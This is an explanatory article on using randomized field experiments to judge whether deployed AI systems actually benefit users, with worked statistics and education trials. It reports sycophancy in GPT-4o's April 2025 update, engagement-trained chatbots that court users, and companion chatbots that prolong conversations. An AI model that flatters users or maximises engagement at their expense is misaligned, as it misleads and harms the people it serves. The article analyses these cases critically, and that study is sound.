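# Field experiments as evidence that deployed AI systems benefit their users

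## What a field experiment measures, and how "beneficial" differs from "harmless"

In a field experiment on an artificial intelligence (AI) system, researchers randomly assign people, or whole groups of people, to have the system or go without it, and then compare the two groups' outcomes. The experiment takes place in the school, clinic, workplace or home where those people would normally use the system. The method has a long history in medicine and a shorter one in economics. Its use on chatbots, AI tutors and clinical assistants is so recent that it has no settled name. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "AI evaluation RCTs" (randomized controlled trials). Policy writers mostly say "human uplift studies", which *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a misnomer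 because not every such study finds uplift.

AI safety testers mostly look for harm, for example by checking whether a model gives dangerous instructions or encourages a user who is in distress. A system can pass these tests and still leave its users no better off than a search engine or a textbook would have. A system is "harmless" if people do not end up appreciably worse off for having it, and "beneficial" if they end up better off than they would have been with whatever they would otherwise have used. The two claims need different statistical tests and different numbers of participants, and people can easily confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

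### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a pupil spends a term with an AI maths tutor and scores 68 out of 100 on the final test. Whether the tutor helped depends on what the pupil would have scored without it. Researchers call this unobservable score the counterfactual.

The usual notation gives each person two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the outcome the person would have with the system, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Neyman introduced the idea for randomized experiments in 1923 and Rubin later extended it to other studies, according to *Causal Inference* (2025), a survey that treats the whole subject as a problem of missing data, because at least one of the two outcomes is always missing. The effect on one person is therefore out of reach, and researchers settle for an average:

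$$\text{average effect} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

E stands for "expected value", here the average over everyone in the population of interest. E[Y(1)] is the average outcome if all of them had the system, and E[Y(0)] is the average outcome if none of them did.

Neither of those situations occurs in a real study. A researcher can see only how people with the system did and how other people without it did. If pupils choose whether to use the tutor, keen pupils may be more likely to sign up, or struggling ones may be, and the comparison mixes the tutor's effect with the differences between pupils. If a coin toss decides who gets the tutor, the pupils who get it are a random sample of all the pupils, so their average score estimates E[Y(1)] for everybody, and the average of the rest estimates E[Y(0)]. The researcher doesn't need to know all the ways in which pupils differ. *The Econometrics of Randomized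 Experiments* (Athey and Imbens, 2016) attributes the special standing of experiments to this control over who gets the treatment.

The National Supported Work program, an American job-training scheme, illustrates how much the lottery can matter. Of the 445 people in the experiment, the 185 who got the training later earned about $1,790 more on average than the others. To see whether luck could explain the gap, Athey and Imbens reshuffle the labels "trained" and "untrained" over the same people many times. Only 0.44 per cent of the reshuffles give a gap at least that large in either direction, which is what a p-value of 0.0044 means. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, analyses a version of the data with a comparison group that was not chosen by lottery. There the trainees earned $8,506 less than the comparison group, but adjusting for recorded characteristics turns this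 into a gain of $1,068. An analyst with only the second dataset could not have known for sure which figure to believe.

### One example worked through

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a school district has 80 maths classes of 25 pupils each. It picks 40 classes by lot and offers their pupils an AI tutor for a term. The other 40 classes, the control group, keep the exercise software they already had. Whatever the control group uses instead of the tutor is called the comparator. At the end of the term, pupils in the classes offered the tutor average 63 points on a common test, and pupils in the control classes average 60.

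The district randomly assigned the tutor to whole classes rather than to individual pupils, a design called cluster randomization. If it had split each class, some of the tutor's effect would have reached the pupils without it, because classmates share tips and passwords, and a teacher who sees half the class using a tutor may well change the lesson for everyone.

The 3-point difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered the system. The average covers every pupil in the offered classes, including those who never opened the tutor. Points on a local test mean little to outsiders, so education researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If the SD is 20 points, the effect is 3/20, or 0.15 SD.

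Suppose that only 60 per cent of the pupils in the offered classes used the tutor, and nobody in the control classes did. The pupils who ignored it presumably gained nothing, so the whole 3-point difference must come from those who used it, and their average gain must be 3/0.6 = 5 points, or 0.25 SD. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. This is the effect on the treated, which here means the effect on pupils whom the offer led to use the tutor (economists also call it the local average treatment effect). It is calculated by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in uptake between the two groups. If 10 per cent of control pupils had used the tutor on their own, the difference in uptake would be 50 percentage points and the estimate would rise to 3/0.5 = 6 points.

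The division relies on two assumptions that the lottery does not guarantee. The first is that the offer discourages nobody from using the tutor if they would otherwise have used it, which is easy to believe. The second is that the offer changes scores only through use of the tutor, and Athey and Imbens warn that this must be justified case by case. It would be false here if teachers in the offered classes used the time they saved to help pupils who were not using the tutor.

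Comparing users with non-users inside the offered classes overstates the tutor's effect if stronger pupils are more likely to use it. Suppose the users average 68 and the non-users 55.5, a gap of 12.5 points. If the users would have averaged 63 without the tutor, its real effect on them is 5 points, and the gap is two and a half times that. Usage statistics from a company's own logs can mislead in the same way.

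How sure can the district be about its 3 points? Another draw of the lottery would have given a somewhat different number. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range built by a procedure that captures the true effect in 95 out of 100 such studies. Since the lottery moved whole classes, the calculation should run on class averages. If these vary with an SD of 6 points on each side, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the chance error) is

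$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{40} + \frac{6^2}{40}} \approx 1.34 \text{ points,}$$

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.4 to 5.6 points. An analyst who treated the 2,000 pupils as 2,000 separate coin tosses would get 1.2 to 4.8, which overstates how much the study found out. For the effect on the treated, dividing both ends by 0.6 gives roughly 0.6 to 9.4.

So the district has evidence of a gain, but it isn't overwhelming. Kelly and colleagues want new causal claims about AI to meet a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The interval would then widen to about −0.8 to 6.8, which includes zero, so the tutor's result would not yet meet their standard.

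### Two claims, two tests

Drug regulators have long had to distinguish "better" from "no worse", and their tests can also be applied to field experiments on AI systems. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out these tests in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). Showing that a system is beneficial requires a superiority test, in which the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference must lie above zero. Showing that it is harmless requires a non-inferiority test, in which the interval must lie above a negative number called the margin, which the researchers fix in advance as the largest loss they would accept.

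Suppose the district declares beforehand that it would tolerate a loss of at most 2 points (0.1 SD). Trial A below is the one just described. Trials B and C are also hypothetical and have the same spread in class averages.

| Trial | Classes per side | Estimated effect | 95% interval | Harmless on this test (all above −2)? | Beneficial (all above 0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +3.0 | +0.4 to +5.6 | Yes | Yes |
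| B | 70 | +0.5 | −1.5 to +2.5 | Yes | Not shown |
| C | 8 | +3.0 | −2.9 to +8.9 | Not shown | Not shown |

Trial C has the same estimate as trial A but supports neither claim, because with only eight classes in each group, the data fit a loss of nearly 3 points about as well as a gain of nearly 9. After trial C, a company could truthfully announce that it had found no statistically significant harm, but this would be very weak evidence that the system is harmless, because smaller trials are more likely to miss real harm.

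On a single outcome, any interval that passes the test for benefit also passes the test for harmlessness. That does not carry across outcomes. The tutor in trial A might raise scores and cost pupils sleep, and the trial would be silent about the sleep unless somebody measured it. (Whether a test score is even the right thing to measure is a further question, and no lottery can answer it.)

Every result in the "harmless" column depends on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, trial B would fail. Aberegg, Hersh and Samore (2017), in *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations*, reviewed 163 non-inferiority trials from five leading medical journals and found no justification for the margin in 58 per cent of them. A generous margin can also let a treatment count as non-inferior when it is statistically significantly worse. In one of those trials, targeted radiotherapy for breast cancer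 led to more local recurrences than treatment of the whole breast, by 0.7 percentage points with an interval from 0.04 to 1.4, but it counted as non-inferior because the margin was 2.5 points. That may be a sensible trade if the new treatment is gentler, but most people would not call it "harmless", so a reader needs to see the interval as well as the label.

The EMA draft also warns against changing a trial's purpose after it fails. If a company sets out to show that its tutor raises scores and finds no improvement, it cannot convincingly present the trial as proof of safety instead, because it would be choosing the margin after seeing the data.

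A poorly run trial makes it easier to conclude that a system is "no worse" than the alternative. Missing data, half-hearted use and treatment reaching the control group all tend to shrink the measured difference between the groups. This can hide a real benefit in a superiority trial and a real harm in a non-inferiority trial. The problem matters for AI because control groups can easily find a chatbot for themselves. Suppose a tutor lowers each user's score by 5 points. If 60 per cent of the pupils offered it use it, and half of the control pupils use something equally bad at home, the difference between the groups is only 5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.5 points, well within the district's margin.

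A claim of benefit is vulnerable to the choice of comparator, which should be what people would really have used without the AI system. The tutor could help students more than an empty study hour but less than the exercise software the school already owns. The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described control groups that had basic internet search, other software or even human experts, and one pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had an AI coding assistant.

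A system that only matches the existing option may still leave people better off overall if it costs a tenth as much or is available at three in the morning. Aberegg and colleagues report that some ethicists accept a non-inferiority trial only if the new option has a known advantage of this kind, though in 11 per cent of the trials they examined they could neither find nor infer one. To claim a benefit on these grounds, researchers have to show that the saving or convenience is real and measure it.

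### Harms too rare for the trial

Suppose that none of the 600 pupils who used the tutor in trial A came to serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 200, with 95 per cent confidence. This follows from the statistician Hanley's "rule of three", which says that if an event happens to none of n people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, provided n is above 30 or so. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) used the rule to warn surgeons against inferring that there is no risk of harm because none has been observed.

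If each person runs a risk p, the chance that all n escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so a clean record would be surprising if the risk were any higher. For 600 users the limit is 3/600, or 1 in 200, which is equivalent to 5,000 people in a million. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the district would need 30,000 users without a single case, and confidence that it would notice a case if one occurred.

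Harm is often even harder to detect in practice, because most serious harms also happen to people who never used the system. If a mental-health crisis affects 1 pupil in 1,000 in an ordinary term and the tutor doubles that rate, a district with 1,000 pupils in each group should expect two cases with the tutor and one without. No analysis could distinguish that difference from chance. Many studies of AI are far smaller. Half of the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had 110 participants or fewer. If 55 of 110 participants have the AI and none comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be above 5 per cent by the rule of three.

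The average score would not reveal such a harm either. If one user in 1,000 has a breakdown and scores 50 points lower as a result, the average among users drops by 0.05 points, which is far too small to detect in a trial whose interval is about 5 points wide. Trial A's finding that the tutor helps on average could be correct even if the tutor caused the kind of harm a parent would most want to know about.

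The average can also obscure milder harms, even common ones. A mean gain of 5 points could occur if every user gained 5, or if a quarter gained 35 and the rest lost 5. Researchers can and should compare subgroups, such as weaker and stronger pupils. But no trial of this kind can directly count the pupils who were made worse off, because nobody ever observes both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same pupil.

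### Testing the model and testing with people

The tests that AI developers run most often examine only the model's outputs. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A refusal test counts how often the model declines requests that it should decline, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score without helping anyone. None of these tests estimates Y(0), how people would have managed without the model, so even a high score cannot show that the model benefits its users.

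Good output sometimes leads to good results for users, but it can also fail to. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well on the scenarios when tested without users. But people who consulted them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their usual resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do next. Users left out information, models misread what users wrote, and users did not always follow good advice. Strong scores in development can also fail to produce good output in a working hospital. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) cites a widely used sepsis prediction model from the software firm Epic that did well in internal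 validation, then missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised false alarms on 18 per cent of patients. Newer benchmarks aim to measure human impact. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) profiles models on matters such as health, learning and relationships, and acknowledges that context affects whether a given behaviour helps or harms.

Bean's study was a randomized trial but not a field experiment, since the participants were handling invented cases rather than their own symptoms. Laboratory and scenario studies of this kind keep tight control over who uses what, but they are less realistic. A field experiment also assigns the system at random, but it takes place in ordinary life, where people have their own reasons to use the system or ignore it, and where it is harder to keep the control group from using it. A quasi-experiment has no random assignment and relies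 on something else having decided who got the system, such as a company's staggered release. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought researchers were missing an easy opportunity here, since companies often release products in phases anyway. Such a study has to assume that whatever set the order of release had nothing to do with how people would have fared without the system. Even the best of these designs tests a model together with the people using it, not the model by itself. Mukundan and colleagues point out that if patients do better when doctors use an AI aid, some of the credit may belong to doctors who caught its mistakes, so the result is little guide to what the aid would do without them.

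## Which outcomes stand for a user's real interests

Random assignment makes two groups comparable, but researchers and companies still have to decide which outcomes to compare. They mostly choose among six kinds: whether people pick the product or return to it, how they rate it, how well they perform while using it, what they can still do without it, what eventually happens to their health or income, and whether they judge on reflection that it was good for them. Any of these can be a poor measure of the user's interests.

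### Six kinds of outcome

People who keep returning to a product usually get something from it, but it isn't always good for them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations between chatbots and heavy users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This is only a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may both write such messages and talk for longer. Still, a company that used message counts to measure satisfaction would have ranked these users among its most satisfied.

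Satisfaction ratings can reflect students' enjoyment of a course, which has some value, but they don't show how much students learned. In a university course that Rojas et al. (2025) studied, students in the section with structured access to AI gave the course better evaluations but did not score higher on exams. Users also can't observe how they would have done without AI. In one trial, software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

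People's performance with an AI can improve while the skill they retain without it declines. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Those with unrestricted AI did better in practice sessions, but after the researchers took it away, they scored 17 per cent lower in maths than students who had never had it.

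Losing a skill harms users only if they need or want it, so a trial shouldn't count every forgotten skill as harm. A pupil who faces an exam without AI clearly needs the skills it tests, but someone who has always hated filling in tax forms may be glad to forget how. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who had already used AI for a task tended to want more of that task automated, while people who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling tended to want less.

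Final outcomes such as health and income seem closest to a user's real interests, but they can conflict with one another. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* that pursuing financial success may temporarily damage a person's relationships or health. A trial that measured only earnings would miss that harm. Final outcomes also take years to appear and have many causes besides the AI, so a trial needs a great many participants to detect the AI's effect.

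The remaining option is the user's own considered judgement, which depends on the information the user has. Bursztyn, Imas and their co-authors asked American parents to guess the result of the Turkish experiment, and on average the parents expected AI to have improved the students' skills. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the parents that skills had declined. Of those parents, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world in which no students could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others. A few sentences about one trial had therefore changed the view of about one parent in eight. Those sentences left out the trial's finding that a version of the AI that guided students instead of giving them answers did little or no lasting harm.

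### When impulses and considered preferences conflict

Economists often assume that people's choices reveal what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that this "revealed preference" assumption can mislead even a company whose only aim is to make its users happy. It gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right about what the guest wanted.

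Their model splits a user of an online platform into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and counts only the forward-looking self's benefit. Items of content arrive one at a time. Each is worth v̄ on average to the forward-looking self, who could get W from doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that this self still wants more. There is also a probability p, which they call "moreishness", that an item hooks the impulsive self, who goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. The expected number of items in a visit, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are

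$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad E[S] = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items that came after the user had had enough, which lengthen the visit and waste the user's time. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

Some invented numbers make the problem plain. Let each item be worth 2 and the alternative 1.

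| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Two of these changes lengthen a visit from 5 items to 8. One raises the user's benefit to 8 and the other cuts it to 2, and a company that sees only the length of visits cannot tell which it has made. A randomized test would not help, because it would estimate the length of visits (T) very precisely without measuring the user's benefit (S). If the company keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user gains nothing from them, and then the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting with the longest visits always leaves the user with a net benefit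 of zero.

In the model, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point, because content that is harder to put down may also be better. The model fits feeds of posts and videos better than chatbots, since many people open a chatbot with a task in mind and a good answer can end the visit early. Among chatbots, it seems most relevant to those that people use for company.

### Products that people use and wish away

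The users in that model are in conflict with themselves, but people whose preferences are consistent can also use a product they would rather nobody had. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, in which real money depended on the answers. TikTok users wanted $55 on average, and Instagram users $47, to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. But the average TikTok user would have paid $24, and the average Instagram user $6, to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own.

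On the usual measure, then, the apps are worth about $50 a month to their users, but on the other measure their value is negative. The most common reason students gave for using an app they wished did not exist was fear of missing out. Many regular users felt this way about an app, though their exact share is less certain. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 33 per cent said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram the figures were 46 and 57 per cent.

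The experiments with parents suggest that AI can have the same effect. The two main experiments included nearly 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Parents' willingness to pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child rose by more than 60 per cent as the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 per cent. The news about the Turkish students made parents more pessimistic about AI and more supportive of a ban, but it had almost no effect on what they would pay, so sales figures would not have revealed the change in their views.

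If nearly everybody already has AI and researchers withhold it from a few people in a field experiment, the control group's results include the disadvantage of lacking what others have. The trial may correctly show that each user is better off with AI than without it, even if users as a group are worse off than before AI arrived.

### The charge of paternalism

If people's choices are an unreliable guide to their interests, somebody else may start deciding for them. OpenAI's staff argued about this in 2020, when the AI companion app Replika was using the company's model. Some employees thought this use too risky for vulnerable people, and others replied that adults should be free to do what they wanted (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

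The reply is strong against Kleinberg and colleagues, who stipulate that the forward-looking self is the true one. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning may regret it the next day, but their later judgment isn't obviously wiser. The reply is weaker against the social media experiment, since the students offered to pay to be rid of the apps. Even there, a campus-wide shutdown would override the preferences of the 40 per cent of TikTok users who did not put a negative value on the app.

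Measuring what people want on reflection, however, does not override anyone's wishes. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that users authorize to help them act on their own longer-term goals from goals that others set for them. A trial can respect that distinction by asking participants at the start what they want the system to do for them, and then checking whether it did. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49 per cent of respondents asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else, and 18 per cent objected to AI that influences their opinions. But these respondents gave up nothing for the truthfulness they asked for, so their answers may not show how much they value it.

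### What companies measure in A/B tests

The most common field experiments on AI are A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users a new version of its product and the rest the current one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), for example, describes how a set of chatbot characters is improved and reports an A/B test for every model update. Because these tests normally compare a new version with the previous one, they can show that version B beats version A on some measure even if people would be better off with neither.

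Most of the measures are of the first two kinds, return and satisfaction. *CharacterFlywheel* reports "breadth", roughly how regularly people use the chatbot, and "depth", the amount of use among people who use it at all. Depth can mislead because leaving out non-users partly undoes the random assignment. If a new version attracts extra casual users, average depth can fall even though nobody is using the chatbot less.

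The Chinese company Baidu tested an AI search system on 1 per cent of its traffic. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) lists as improvements a 1.45 per cent fall in how often people changed their query and a 0.52 per cent rise in the time they spent. Fewer changed queries suggest that people found what they wanted, but more time might mean either that they were absorbed in reading or that they took longer to find the answer.

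*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. A model predicted which replies would get a heart emoji, and the chatbot was rewarded for writing such replies. Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to be active a week or two later. In a live test of three versions, the one trained most strongly to earn hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. Users give hearts to only about one message in a thousand, so this may amount to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell in offline tests, and with too much of this training it began ending its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!", since users often give a heart when they say goodbye.

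Companies rarely see long-term results because, according to *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), keeping a control group on an old model costs money and gives customers inconsistent products. Some developers acknowledge the limits of what they measure instead. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) presents a method for predicting engagement, including whether a user returns within six hours, and recommends it for choosing which versions to test but "never as a launch criterion or a welfare measure".

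### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how far such measures can mislead when an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The fullest account of this sycophancy is the company's own, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

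Before release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results looked good. It then A/B tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it gave more weight to the users' response.

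OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It called the launch "the wrong call" and conceded that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes an earlier statement in which OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on expert judgement, even when the A/B results look good.

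Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the random assignment failed. The test seems to have correctly identified which version users preferred, but OpenAI had no measure of whether the advice was good for them. Nobody measured this afterwards either, so the case that the update harmed people rests on individual conversations and expert judgement rather than on a comparison of outcomes.

### Whether A/B testing selects for retention

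Some critics argue that A/B testing works like natural selection, in that whatever keeps people coming back survives from one version to the next, whether or not it helps them. The GPT-4o episode gives this argument some support. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users given the April update were more likely to return daily, and by then the rate of return had become an important measure inside the company. Six months later, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company watches whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but the claim again relies on the revealed-preference assumption.

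There is also evidence against this view. The flattery in GPT-4o came from training, and the A/B test only failed to detect it. A test that gives one yes or no per update also has little influence on a model compared with training, which adjusts the model over a vast number of responses. And because the update combined several changes, users may have liked it for the better memory rather than the flattery.

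Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested the demand for flattery more directly. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about, for example, investments and charitable giving. For each decision, they were randomly assigned no chatbot, an ordinary one, or one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot offered 63 per cent more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, but still improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on questions with a right answer. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weak. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, they found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

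These were short exchanges about set problems, which are very different from months of confiding in a companion. Still, they make it hard to believe that users always reward more flattery. The critics are probably right that a company that uses return rates to decide what to launch will sometimes release a version that keeps people coming back without helping them. But that doesn't mean A/B testing has made chatbots steadily worse, and the evidence so far is against a general trend towards flattery.

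### Attempts to define benefit directly

Some researchers prefer to define good outcomes than to infer them from behaviour. In a position paper, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, contrast "negative alignment", which aims to prevent harm, with "positive alignment", which means developing AI systems that remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. Under their definition, users shape this support for themselves, and it leaves room for different ideas of a good life. In the research they draw on, flourishing covers health, life satisfaction, purpose, character and close relationships. The paper does not measure people or models.

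Hilliard and colleagues built the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which grades models' answers to 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, using other language models to judge the open-ended answers. Like other benchmarks, it grades only what models write. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The overall score is a geometric mean, so uneven results lower it. For example, scores of 90 and 40 have an ordinary average of 65 but a geometric mean of 60. The choice of dimensions matters at least as much as the averaging method. Hilliard and colleagues added "Faith and Spirituality" to a list from Harvard researchers, and models did worse on it than on most other dimensions, but a secular user might reasonably not care about that result.

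ImpactBench comes closer to real use because it grades whole conversations, but the users are simulated and another model judges the results. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful, and tests each in six scenarios on ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7 per cent of cases and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1 per cent. They did worst on learning, often doing a student's thinking for them. In emotional conversations, they invited the user to keep talking in all but 1.7 per cent of cases. This is what one would expect if companies select for retention, though ordinary training in friendliness could have the same result. The simulated users press the models to misbehave, so these are not rates for everyday use, and MIT Media Lab states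 that the scores do not directly measure effects on users.

Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that researchers should measure the users themselves. They would treat a chatbot as an intervention, as a medical trial treats a drug, and track its users over months with established questionnaires on well-being, loneliness, dependence and confidence in their own abilities. Such questionnaires are slow and tiresome to fill in, and interest is growing in having software estimate the answers from what people type. Mitchell and colleagues see promise in this but warn that, for now, the estimates are only weak approximations of a person's state of mind.

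## Randomized trials in schools and universities

Education is a convenient field for testing AI because schools already give pupils regular exams that they take without help. Researchers can give some classes a chatbot, then measure how well pupils work with it and how well they work after it is removed. Much of the public argument about AI in schools comes from people citing one of these results as if it were the other.

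### Two tutors in a Turkish high school

The trial that Bursztyn and colleagues described to parents took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues report in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) that nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes attended four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic at the board, and the pupils practised on a set of problems, then sat an exam on closely similar problems without books or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

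The classes differed only in how pupils practiced. Control classes had their notes and textbook. Some of the other classes also had laptops with GPT Base, a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4 much as ChatGPT did at the time. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. Teachers used these instructions to give the model the solution to each problem and the mistakes pupils usually make, and to tell it to give hints without revealing the answer. The researchers used a computer program to divide the classes into well-matched groups, but the school fills its ordinary classes at random, so chance still decided which group each pupil was in.

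An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives results that work out as follows, out of 100:

| What pupils had during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot (GPT Base) | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Guarded tutor (GPT Tutor) | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

Popular accounts often conflate the last two rows. FutureEd, an education think tank, reported in a summary that pupils who used AI to study maths learned less than pupils who practised without it. That is true of pupils who used the plain chatbot but not of those who used the guarded tutor, which was also AI. Quoting the 127 per cent as a gain in learning would be just as wrong, because the pupils earned those marks while using a tutor that had access to the solutions.

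The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 0.19 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.35 to −0.04. The interval for the guarded tutor runs from about −0.11 to +0.08 SD, so the trial detected neither harm nor benefit to exam scores. If the school had set 0.1 SD in advance as the largest acceptable drop, the guarded tutor would have narrowly failed the test for harmlessness.

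Bastani and colleagues conclude that the plain chatbot, GPT Base, harmed pupils mostly because they used it as a crutch, rather than because they picked up its mistakes. Pupils' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers put that question to GPT Base ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Their estimates imply that it raised practice scores by about 36 points on problems it always got right and lowered them by about 9 on problems where its reasoning was always wrong, as one would expect if pupils were copying. On the exam, however, the loss did not clearly depend on how often the chatbot had gone wrong on the matching practice problem. If the researchers are right, a more accurate chatbot would not prevent this harm and might lead pupils to rely on it more.

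Distraction from the laptops seems unlikely to explain the gap, since pupils with the guarded tutor had laptops too and did not do clearly worse. A bigger limitation is that pupils took the exam at the end of the same 90-minute session. The trial therefore shows what they remembered minutes later, but not whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of the year. Pupils also misjudged how the tools affected them. Those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

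### Better work without more learning

If researchers let students use AI during the test, they measure only assisted performance. Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs*, with 1,053 first-year students at an unnamed European university. Students had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on getting alumni to know about and use the university's merchandise shop. Master's students marked the answers from 1 to 5. Access to ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.86 points, from about 2.1 to nearly 3.

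That is a large gain, and it matters to anyone whose job will consist of such tasks done with ChatGPT, but it is not evidence that the students learned any marketing. The grading also favored conventional answers. The researchers had randomly assigned some students to be taught to reason about causes and mechanisms, and these students produced more varied ideas but did not score higher. The small number of classes is also a statistical concern, since the researchers randomly assigned only 13 classes to four conditions, or about three per condition.

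Other trials have found, as in Turkey, that AI improved students' performance while they used it but not their learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026) summarize several in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. In a trial by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned to program in Python. Those with an AI that could write code did 1.67 standard deviations better during training but no better on a test immediately afterwards. In a trial by Bassner and colleagues, university students did a 90-minute Java exercise with ordinary ChatGPT, an AI tutor that guided them, or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the control group. In both trials, the AI users ended up level with the control group, whereas students who used the plain chatbot in Turkey ended up behind.

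### A trial in which ordinary ChatGPT helped

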